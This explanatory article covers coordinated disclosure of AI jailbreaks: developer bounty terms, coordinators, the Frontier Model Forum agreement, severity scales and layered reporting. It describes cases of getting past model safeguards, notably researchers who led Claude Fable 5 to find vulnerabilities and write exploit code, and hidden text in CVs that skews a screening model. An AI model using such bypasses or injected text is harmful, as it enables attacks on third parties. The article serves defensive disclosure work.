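Large developers differ a good deal in how they handle jailbreak reports, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that make a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted into these programs and sign a confidentiality agreement, and they need the developer's consent before telling anyone else.

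Anthropic has a much more open programme for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement. Finders may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have.

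The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon accepts reports about any supplier's product. Its *Vulnerability Reporting Form* lets finders use a pseudonym and write comments that suppliers will not see. CERT/CC gives finders' contact details to suppliers unless they opt out in the form's contact settings.

In the US, finders can also report to the government through CISA, whose *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* allows anonymous reports. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, CISA aims to publish at the same time as the supplier and the finder, so that users get clear advice from everyone at once. CISA and CERT/CC used to share an intake platform, but according to a notice on CERT/CC's form, finders who want CISA to act should use a new one, VINCE-NT, after 17 November 2026.

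| Route | Who may use it | What is in scope | Who else learns of the report | May the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons bounties | Accepted researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement | Jailbreaks that obtain help with weapons | Nobody, unless the developer passes it on | Only with the developer's consent |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Any affected developer the finder tells | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
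| Coordinator (CERT/CC) | Anyone, under a pseudonym if they wish | Vulnerabilities in any product | Affected suppliers | Yes, normally on the common date |
| Closed group (Frontier Model Forum) | Companies that signed its agreement | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities of advanced models | The other signatories | No, exchanges are confidential |
| Government body (CISA) | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Anything that could help defeat a security control | Affected suppliers | Yes, ideally when CISA and the supplier do |
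| Public database (AI Incident Database) | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any AI system | Everyone | The report itself becomes public |

A public database suits the misread scans, but it is the wrong place for a jailbreak that still works.

Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting systems and found that they differed widely. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Nine allowed public disclosure, although a developer's jailbreak bounty can have stricter terms than its ordinary security programme. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Recipients said they urgently need to know whether the finder has published the weakness or is about to, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms included that question.

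Eight of the systems had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers tell competitors about flaws that might also affect the competitors' systems.

### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI so that a finder can report a flaw to several organisations with one form. The system first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system directs the finder to the proper authorities and does not take the report, because merely possessing or sending such evidence can be a crime. Of the twelve systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave any guidance on such cases.

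The answers to the other two questions determine which parts of the form appear. For instance, the finder must describe possible attackers only if an attack is plausible. Six fields are required, and a full report can have up to 30. FLARE-AI then produces the report in a standard format that recipients' software can read.

Finders can download this file and send it themselves, or let FLARE-AI send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI sends reports through official email addresses or direct connections to the recipients' systems. When a report names a model, the software adds the organisations concerned to the distribution list. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, so there is no central collection for an attacker to steal.

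This system makes it easy to tell too many people. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking, as in the earlier example, sending a working jailbreak to three developers and a coordinator creates about a 4% chance of a leak, and sending it to 24 organisations raises that to 21%. The suggested list can also include incident databases, some of which publish what they receive. A finder with a working jailbreak should remove the databases from the list and add them after the weakness is fixed.

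FLARE-AI delivers a report, but the finder or a coordinator must still agree an embargo with the recipients and get them to act. The system does not prepare reports for regulators, so a company that must report a serious incident under the AI Act has to do that separately. Longpre and colleagues also leave for future work the weaknesses that spread through fine-tuning, hosted services or shared training data, the kind the screening firm is most likely to inherit.

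Nobody has yet shown that the system gets weaknesses repaired sooner. The team consulted 49 experts, mostly from North America and Europe, and had security researchers use prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. These sessions exposed confusing terms and missing options, which the team corrected. The sessions did not test whether more people would report flaws or whether developers would respond faster.

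### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Some weaknesses may reach other developers without the finder's help. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, agreed to share information about weaknesses and dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from 2026, gives three categories:

- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data
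- threats, such as information about people who are trying to break into or manipulate models
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

A company could therefore send other members a collection of jailbreaks, a warning about a group of attackers, or evidence that models have become better at a dangerous task. The Forum's legal and technical arrangements are meant to keep exchanges confidential, protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

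The Forum reports that its members have shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this has helped them make their models safer. It has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

The update contains no figures or cases to support these claims, such as the number of warnings, how many members contributed, how long repairs took, or an example of a warning that prevented an attack. Longpre and colleagues did not find much sharing between competitors, but outsiders would not see confidential exchanges. The Forum could publish yearly totals without revealing any weakness, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for this kind of information.

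An independent researcher cannot report a jailbreak under the agreement but can ask a member to pass it on. The screening firm is also outside the agreement and will probably remain so for some time. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other developers of advanced models, and to build further channels with governments and others "as needed".

### The dispute over secrecy terms

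Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Gleave, who heads the testing organisation FAR.AI, object mainly to confidentiality agreements that never end. They quote terms under which participants in Anthropic's bounty may not disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without consent. Under OpenAI's terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Neither set of terms clearly allows a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

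Researchers who refuse these terms may have nowhere else to report a weakness. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the address SpaceXAI gives for problems with its models. He included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Some researchers post their jailbreaks on social media instead, where attackers can use them before the developer reacts. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may have a reason to sell a jailbreak.

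Developers also decide for themselves how serious a report is, often by criteria they don't publish. A company that advertises how well its model withstands attacks has a reason to play down a successful attack. Even Gleave's organisation, which tests models for several developers before release, finds that they dispute how serious a weakness is, set their own timetables for repairs and do not promise to act.

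Both men find jailbreaks or lead people who do, so they would benefit from more freedom and credit for finders. But they concede that attackers could do serious harm with a jailbreak published before it is fixed, which is the developers' main reason for secrecy. Their proposed agreements would still keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but researchers could warn governments and other affected developers, and could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period.

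This narrows the dispute to how long secrecy should last and who else may know. Once a developer has blocked a jailbreak, keeping the exact prompt secret may still protect the public if the same method works on other models, or if attackers could adapt it. If it works on other models, their developers need to be told, which an open-ended secrecy agreement may prevent. If attackers could adapt it, the repair is incomplete and the developer should keep working on it. Neither case is a good reason to permanently bar a researcher from saying that the weakness existed and how long the developer took to respond.

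Fear of liability may also keep companies silent. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its models' risks could help someone suing it to prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this discourages companies from acknowledging reports. They note that OpenAI supported a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then backed away from it. OpenAI's support for the bill shows that it was concerned about liability, but not that any developer ignored a report for that reason.

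#### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google does not consider disclosure programmes the right way to deal with jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google relies instead on the reporting tools in its products. However, Longpre and colleagues found that Google's security programme accepts three of the four types of prompt attack it defines, while reports about harmful content go elsewhere.

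Google has a point that a developer can rarely make a model immune to jailbreaks by correcting a line of code. A programme that promised a complete fix within 90 days would often fail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Even without a lasting fix, a developer may be able to add a filter or watch for people using a jailbreak, but only if it knows the jailbreak exists.

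The reporting tools also collect too little information. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could mark an answer as unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and could not track the report. A separate form for illegal content came with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither tool had a place to describe the method used to get the answer, so someone who knew a universal jailbreak could report only individual answers. Google could accept a description of the method without promising when it would fix the weakness.

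#### A neutral clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and regularly share jailbreaks with one another. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would check who the finder is, grade the report by common criteria, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish. Developers would fund the bounties, and the clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks people found in each model and how long developers took to fix them.

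A finder would then deal with only one organisation, and no developer could suppress a report by ignoring it. But the clearinghouse would need experts in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to judge whether a model's answers were dangerous. It would also have to store working jailbreaks while developers repaired their models, which FLARE-AI avoids by storing nothing. If developers could withdraw their funding when they disliked the grades, the clearinghouse would soon lose its independence.

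The proposal covers model developers better than the companies that build on their models. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, an earlier plan by Longpre and Appel, called for a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send reports along the whole supply chain, including to data providers, system developers and the sites that host models. Such a centre would be more likely to warn the screening firm. To limit leaks, it would need to send most recipients a version of the report without the jailbreak.

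### Whether Gold Eagle covers models

The US government's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, seems to be meant for flaws in software rather than weaknesses in AI models. The order that created it, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a body that "coordinates and deconflicts scanning for software vulnerabilities", checks the findings and helps distribute patches. The order describes AI as a means of finding software flaws and does not mention jailbreaks or other weaknesses in models.

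Later descriptions are consistent with this. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) referred to "cyber vulnerabilities" in software, networks and critical infrastructure. CISA describes Gold Eagle as a tool for receiving and checking "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting" and removing duplicates, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein.

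The law behind CISA's disclosure work defines a security vulnerability as "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help defeat a security control. A jailbreak might reveal such a vulnerability, since a model is arguably software and its safeguards are arguably security controls. This could support a wider scope for Gold Eagle, but the definition applies to CISA's disclosure work in general, and the order does not use it to define what Gold Eagle accepts.

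Gold Eagle appears to cover the code around a model but probably not weaknesses in the model itself. If an AI agent found a flaw in vLLM that let an outsider take over the server, it would fit the order's wording. A universal jailbreak probably would not, and the misread scans almost certainly would not. A prompt injection that makes an AI agent run an attacker's program is a borderline case, because the developer of the agent's software may be able to stop it with an ordinary patch. Someone who finds such an injection should ask before sending any details.

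Gold Eagle is for organisations that produce or handle large numbers of AI-discovered vulnerabilities. A finder who only wants to report a flaw in code does not need to join, and CISA advises continuing to use its existing disclosure platform for ordinary reports. The water industry's sharing centre, WaterISAC, is a participant, and its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* describes how members can apply.

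It is not yet clear how much Gold Eagle adds, even for software. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), disclosure expert Katie Moussouris said that checking reports, removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would be valuable. But she thought that CERT/CC, which handles the intake, had too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months, and that the central store would attract attackers. Alex Stamos, security chief of the software company Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in and would have preferred to see CISA's staff and partnerships rebuilt.

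The arrangement also depends on the 2015 information-sharing act, which Congress keeps renewing only for short periods. A senior official told reporters at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the act, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Wiley Rein's lawyers suggest companies check whether Gold Eagle's participation terms would protect them if the act lapsed.

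### A weakness that affects three developers

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on three developers' hosted models across many kinds of harmful request. Developer A accepts jailbreak reports from anyone. Developer B accepts them only through a bounty with an open-ended confidentiality agreement. Developer C excludes them from its disclosure programme. The researcher could proceed as follows.

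1. **Decide whether to keep it private.** Attackers could use this jailbreak at once, and each developer may be able to block it, so it should stay private for now. If the weakness only made the models misread scanned documents, the researcher could tell all three developers and the public on the same day.

2. **Collect no more than the report needs.** The researcher should confirm the jailbreak on each model, note the version and how they accessed it, and stop. They should remove dangerous details from the answers they keep. Testing of this kind may break a developer's terms of use, and a safe harbour may not apply where the developer excludes jailbreaks. A researcher worried about this can get legal advice or report under a pseudonym.

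3. **Read B's agreement before signing it.** If it would stop the researcher from warning A and C, they should ask B for a written exception. If B refuses, they should not sign. They will probably lose the bounty, but they can still warn the others and report to B through a coordinator.

4. **Ask CERT/CC to coordinate.** The report should name all three developers and ask for a common publication date. CERT/CC may have a contact at C who will read a report that C's own programme would reject. If it declines the case, the researcher can write to all three developers on the same day and propose the same date to each. FLARE-AI can prepare the report, but the researcher should send it only to the developers and the coordinator.

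5. **Let the fastest developer act.** A should not have to wait for B and C before it adds a filter to its hosted model, since the filter reveals little to outsiders. It should wait for the common date before describing the jailbreak publicly.

6. **Find out whether anyone can download the models.** If C also releases its model's weights, it should warn the companies it knows are running downloaded copies, and tell them how to limit the damage. The researcher should keep the working prompt out of any publication for as long as those copies remain exposed.

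7. **Ask who will warn everyone else.** Any of the three that belongs to the Frontier Model Forum can tell the other members. Each developer should also say how it will inform companies that build on its model, because the screening firm may not be on anyone's list. There is little reason to send this jailbreak to Gold Eagle. If part of the problem turns out to be a flaw in a shared code library, the researcher should report that part separately to the library's maintainers.

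8. **Publish in stages.** On the agreed date, the researcher can name the affected models, describe the method in general terms and say which developers have blocked it. The same account can go into a public database. The exact prompt should stay private if it still works on any model, including one that the researcher has not tested but has good reason to think is vulnerable.

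## Judging severity and deciding how much detail each recipient gets

Coordinating the response to a jailbreak that affects several developers is easier if everyone agrees how serious it is, but they often don't. In June 2026, a dispute over the severity of one report took a leading AI model offline for more than two weeks.

### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It also gave a small group of partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

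Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with White House officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

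The administration said little publicly about the technical details. It called the source a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue and return Fable to general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

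Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that applying a general standard of recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic had also shown Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert. She wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had used code with known flaws and code in which they had planted new ones. She considered the model's behaviour ordinary defensive work that nobody could remove without making the model worse at defence. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles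 cyber defenders*.

Several facts remain in dispute:

- **Who asked for the tests.** A Politico source suggested that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that this was unclear.
- **How much warning Anthropic had.** CNAS writes that the directive came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable the model. A source familiar with the company said it had heard of no national security threat beforehand and got 90 minutes to comply.
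- **How many jailbreaks there were.** CNAS refers to findings by Amazon and several other companies. Anthropic understood that the government had received one.
- **Whether the model wrote an exploit.** Windows Report has Anthropic maintaining that its safeguards prevented working exploit code, while the company's later post acknowledges one demonstration.
- **Why the government acted.** Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether security concerns or hostility to Anthropic lay behind the controls.

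The most important disagreement was whether Fable 5 had given the researchers anything they could not have got elsewhere. Anthropic said on 12 June that other public models could find the same flaws. It later tested whether eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the exploit demonstration, and all eight did. The affected company ran these tests itself, but Alex Stamos, who organised the letter and had spoken with technical staff on the case, also told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

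To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Moussouris was therefore wrong if she meant that nobody could block the technique, but right that blocking it would hinder defenders. In July, she was still complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

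### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the models returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below.

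The grader scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other AI models. Output that an expert must sort through to find the useful parts scores lower.
- *Breadth* is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
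- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A published technique gets full points. One that took months of specialist work, and that a trusted finder has kept confidential, gets none.

If the capability gain is zero, the grader assigns CJS-0 and stops. Otherwise, the grader adds up the points to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, if nobody can block the jailbreak soon, or if it becomes much more dangerous when combined with another open finding.

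Suppose a researcher discovers a jailbreak that lets a hosted model find web application flaws that other tools usually miss. Each criterion in the table below is worth up to four points. The points and the bands that follow are invented for illustration.

| Criterion | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Experts find serious flaws much faster than with other tools | 3 |
| Breadth | It works for several types of flaw, but not for other stages of an attack | 2 |
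| Ease of weaponisation | It usually works by the second try, and the output needs little editing | 3 |
| Discoverability | The researcher spent months on it and has told only the developer | 0 |

On a scale where 1 to 4 points is low, 5 to 8 medium, 9 to 12 high and 13 to 16 critical, this jailbreak scores 8, which is medium. If a recipient of the report posts the technique online, discoverability rises to 4 and the severity becomes high. Severity therefore depends partly on how confidential the sharing channel is, and the grade needs an update after any leak.

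Adding the points can produce odd results. With these bands, a jailbreak that gives experts an extraordinary new capability but scores zero on everything else gets 4 points and is rated low. One that offers a slight gain but is broad, easy and public could get 13 and be rated critical. Graders may use their discretion to raise a level but not to lower it, so they can correct only the first result.

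The score also falls as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in the Log4j library. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could have found the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0. Scoring this way makes sense for deciding whether to block a jailbreak, because blocking it achieves little if attackers can use another model. But it also means each powerful model released with weak safeguards lowers the score of jailbreaks in all other models.

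Amazon's finding would probably have scored very low on this scale if Anthropic's tests were right. The administration could still have disputed the tests, but both sides would have known that they needed to establish what other models could do with the same code.

Other scales use different criteria. CNAS proposes four: universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, how widely available it is, and "depth", meaning whether it works only for a single question or also through a long conversation or an agent's extended task. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, which a bounty programme uses, bases 40% of its score on the number of vendors and models affected. The CJS criteria leave that number out, although a coordinator needs it to decide whom to warn. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own system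 in November, which grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

### Why the software scale does not fit

Ferreira calls the Forum's proposal "CVSS-style". The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST maintains, is the standard severity scale for software vulnerabilities. It scores each one from 0 to 10, and scores of 9 and above are critical. The base score depends on how hard the vulnerability is to exploit, for example whether an attacker needs an account or a user's help, and on how much an attack could harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems.

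The basic score does not depend on what other tools can do. Log4Shell scored 10 in 2021 and still does, though users can add information about current attacks and their own systems to get a more specific score.

CVSS works reasonably well for hidden text in a CV, because an outsider can use the text to corrupt the screening tool's results. It works badly for jailbreaks. A jailbreak looks very easy to exploit, since anyone with an account may be able to use it, but it may not harm the model's own data or service. The victims are the people the attacker later uses the answer to harm, so a strict grader could score even a universal jailbreak 0. Intigriti, a bug-bounty company, considers CVSS the right tool for many AI security findings but not for AI safety.

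The CJS scale has the opposite gap. CVs with inflated lists of skills don't help anyone hack, so the weakness they exploit would be rated CJS-0 or fall outside the scale. It may still be the screening firm's most urgent weakness of the year, because employers could be rejecting better applicants.

The firm therefore needs a judgement about its own product as well as the supplier's score. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two other software systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. SSVC uses a series of questions to reach a decision, such as whether to act now or wait for routine maintenance. The questions differ for suppliers, users and coordinators. An employer that rejects applicants automatically and one whose recruiters read every CV could both be right to reach different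 decisions about the same weakness.

### Who assigns the grade

For ordinary software, the supplier or the organisation that issues the CVE identifier usually calculates the CVSS score, and anyone else can publish a different one. Disagreements rarely matter much, because users can install the patch either way. They can matter more with jailbreaks, because a developer can lose its product if the grade is high and a finder can lose a bounty if it is low.

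Developers have the best evidence for judging severity, including logs and the model's internal activity, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how developers contest severity even with established testers. The CJS scale has a similar problem. Anthropic based its defence of Fable 5 on the scale's first criterion, although Amazon, which made the report about Fable 5, is also helping to write the scale. Finders may exaggerate severity, especially if they are paid by severity or compete with the developer.

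CNAS would have the government judge severity. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and grade it. Their results would carry more weight than Anthropic's comparison with other models, which the company cited on 12 June. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems and might benefit from a jailbreak that stays unfixed. Warner's doubts about the Fable decision also suggest that a grade from officials would not settle every argument about motive.

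A single overall score doesn't show where the parties disagree. If the finder and the developer each publish their score for every criterion, with the evidence, a third party only has to examine the scores that differ. They should choose that third party before there is anything to grade. Anthropic picked Moussouris during the dispute, and administration officials dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios.

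### Dividing a report into layers

The severity of a weakness determines how urgently a supplier should warn people, but not how much detail each recipient needs. The supplier can split a report into five layers and give each recipient only the layers it will use.

| Layer | Who needs it | How someone could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a weakness exists | Everyone who relies on the product, including employers | To decide where to start searching |
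| Affected versions | Companies that run the component | To choose targets |
| Mitigations | Engineers and cloud hosts who can change settings | To work out which part is faulty |
| Test for exposure | Companies that cannot tell from the version alone | To find vulnerable systems that belong to others |
| Reproducing material | People who write or check the repair | To carry out the attack |

Each layer should be a separate document with its own Traffic Light label. If the supplier puts everything in one file, the most sensitive paragraph determines the label for the whole file, and the employer gets nothing. All five documents should carry the same reference number so that recipients can match later updates to the original notice.

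A notice must tell its readers what to do. A vague warning such as "A weakness exists in our model" alarms customers without helping them, and attackers learn from it that a search may be worthwhile. An instruction such as "Do not reject anyone on the score alone until 15 January" lets employers act at once while giving attackers little more information.

Suppliers have to design the test for exposure carefully, because a test that sends the attack to see whether it works is itself an exploit. A safer test for a code library checks the version and the relevant setting from inside the customer's own system, so an outsider cannot run it on somebody else's server. Jailbreaks are harder to test for safely. Even if the test prompt asks for something harmless, a reader can replace that request with a harmful one. The developer or a trusted tester should therefore run the prompt on the customer's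 product and return only the result.

The less sensitive layers can also reveal the more sensitive ones. A mitigation that names a function reveals nearly as much as the patch, and a link to a draft repair in a public repository reveals everything. Before sending the less sensitive layers, the supplier can give them to an engineer who has not seen the rest, and perhaps to an AI agent, and ask each to guess the weakness. If they succeed within an hour, attackers probably will too.

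### Inventories and exposure statements

A company can use the layer on affected versions only if it knows what software it runs. A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. The US government's 2021 minimum requirements for an SBOM include each component's supplier, name and version, and its relationship to the others. In August 2025, CISA published a draft update that would add a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to keep an SBOM covering at least their products' direct dependencies.

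The two main formats for these lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also describe models and datasets. Official guidance came later for AI inventories than for software, and in 2025 the G7's cybersecurity working group set out a shared vision for AI bills of materials. The screening firm's inventory should at least name the base model and its version, the fine-tuned copy, any add-on files, the batches of purchased hiring records, the embedding model and the serving library.

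A fingerprint identifies only an exact copy. Fine-tuning changes the weights and so the fingerprint, which means a scanner searching for the base model's fingerprint will miss the firm's fine-tuned version, so the inventory has to record which model the firm started from. For a hosted model, the firm has no file to fingerprint and must rely on the supplier's version name, which is useless if the supplier changes the model without changing the name. An inventory built by a package manager will also miss code that developers copied by hand.

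Even an accurate inventory produces false alarms, because a product can contain a vulnerable component without being vulnerable. A *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange* (VEX) statement gives a product one of four statuses for a particular vulnerability: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A supplier that marks its product "not affected" should explain why, for instance that the product never runs the faulty code. Software can read these statements and remove the false alarms.

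Suppose there is a flaw in vLLM's code for running a model across several machines. The firm's inventory lists vLLM, and its scanner raises an alarm. If the firm uses only one machine, it can send employers a VEX statement that its tool is "not affected". It should not write "fixed", because the flaw would affect the tool if the firm added a second machine.

Weaknesses in models fit this system less well. Many have no CVE identifier, so the developer has to supply another reference that recipients' software can match. A model fine-tuned from a vulnerable base should start as "under investigation", since Tan and colleagues found that jailbreaks often, but not always, carry over. A firm under pressure from customers may be tempted to write "not affected" in a VEX statement before anyone has checked. A public list of affected products also helps attackers choose targets.

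These records can greatly reduce the number of people who need sensitive details. Suppose a supplier has 400 customers, of whom 60 run the affected version and 15 of those use the faulty feature. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking, sending the detailed report to all 400 makes a leak about 98% likely. Sending it only to the 60 reduces that to 45%, and sending it only to the 15 reduces it to 14%. The supplier can do this without collecting every customer's inventory, by sending all 400 the notice and a list of the affected versions, then letting those who are affected ask for more detail.

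### Ways to share less

Some recipients need protection from an attack but don't need to see it. A supplier can give them a *detection rule*, which lets their software recognise the attack. Security firms in Microsoft's early-warning programme turn technical details into such protections, so their customers never handle the details.

Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 is similar, since it protects everyone who uses the model without telling them Amazon's technique. However, the figure of over 99% applies to that technique and is weak evidence about variations. A simple rule may also contain the phrase it looks for, which would reveal the sample to an attacker. Keeping the rule on the supplier's servers avoids this, although attackers can still send many variations and see which get through. Off-the-shelf detectors did poorly on real applications, which suggests that a general rule may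 not work at all for hidden text in CVs. The firm may need to test any rule on its own documents before relying on it.

When a trusted third party tests models, customers can compare the results without seeing the jailbreaks used. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes safety results for 78 model releases but keeps its test items private. In November 2026, it reported a 1.4% chance that a jailbreak seeking help with chemical weapons would succeed within one attempt on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 5.7% chance on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

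A customer has to trust the tester, because outsiders cannot inspect the private test items, and the result does not cover the customer's own fine-tuned copy of the model. CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but customers would have learned more from a published figure.

A finder can use cryptography to prove that an exploit exists without showing it. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, one party convinces another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The finder and the supplier first agree on a program and on what counts as a failure, such as reading memory that should be out of reach. The finder then runs the program on a secret input and converts a record of the run into a mathematical proof. The supplier checks the proof and learns that some input causes the failure, but not which one.

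In 2023, researchers used the tool Cheesecloth to produce such proofs for two flaws in real software, Heartbleed in an old version of OpenSSL and a memory flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Both flaws were already public, so the work showed that the method is possible but did not show whether it speeds up disclosure. A proof could stop a supplier from dismissing a report as invented. But the supplier still needs the details to write a patch, and the effort of preparing a proof is hard to justify if the supplier will read an ordinary report.

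The method is further from practical use for language models. A finder cannot prove anything about the inner workings of a hosted model without its weights. In 2024, the research system zkLLM proved in under 15 minutes that a model with 13 billion parameters had produced a given output, but it was designed to let model owners keep their weights secret. Jailbreaks are also harder to verify, because a computer can check whether a program read forbidden memory much more reliably than it can check whether an answer would help someone build a weapon.

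A finder who only wants to prove priority can use a much simpler method. They add random text to the report, publish the fingerprint of the result and keep the report and random text private. When they later release both, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. This proves that the finder had the report when they published the fingerprint, but not that the exploit works.

### A layered report for the screening tool

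Suppose the model's developer confirms that the model gives too much weight to lists of skills. Some applicants already add such lists, so the developer cannot wait for a repaired model before reporting the weakness. It could send the following report, whose names, numbers and dates are invented. All five parts carry the reference M-2026-14.

1. **Notice, for employers and the public.** "Some applications may receive higher scores than the applicant's qualifications justify. Check the skills that applicants claim, and do not reject anyone on the score alone. We will update this notice by 15 January."

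2. **Affected versions, for companies that use the model.** "Versions 3.1 and 3.2 are affected. Version 3.0 is not affected, because we had not yet added the training data that caused the problem. Models fine-tuned from 3.1 or 3.2 are under investigation." The developer also sends this as a VEX statement. It gives the severity as CJS-0, since the weakness does not help with cyberattacks, but adds that companies should treat it as urgent if they use scores to reject people automatically.

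3. **Mitigations, for the screening firm's engineers.** "Score the skills section separately and limit its share of the total. Send an application to a recruiter if its rank depends mainly on that section." The cloud host does not need this part, because it cannot change how the firm calculates scores.

4. **Test for exposure, for the screening firm.** "Run the attached program on past applications, on your own servers. It removes the skills section from each application, scores it again and reports which shortlists change." The program only removes text, so it contains no example of a list that raises a score.

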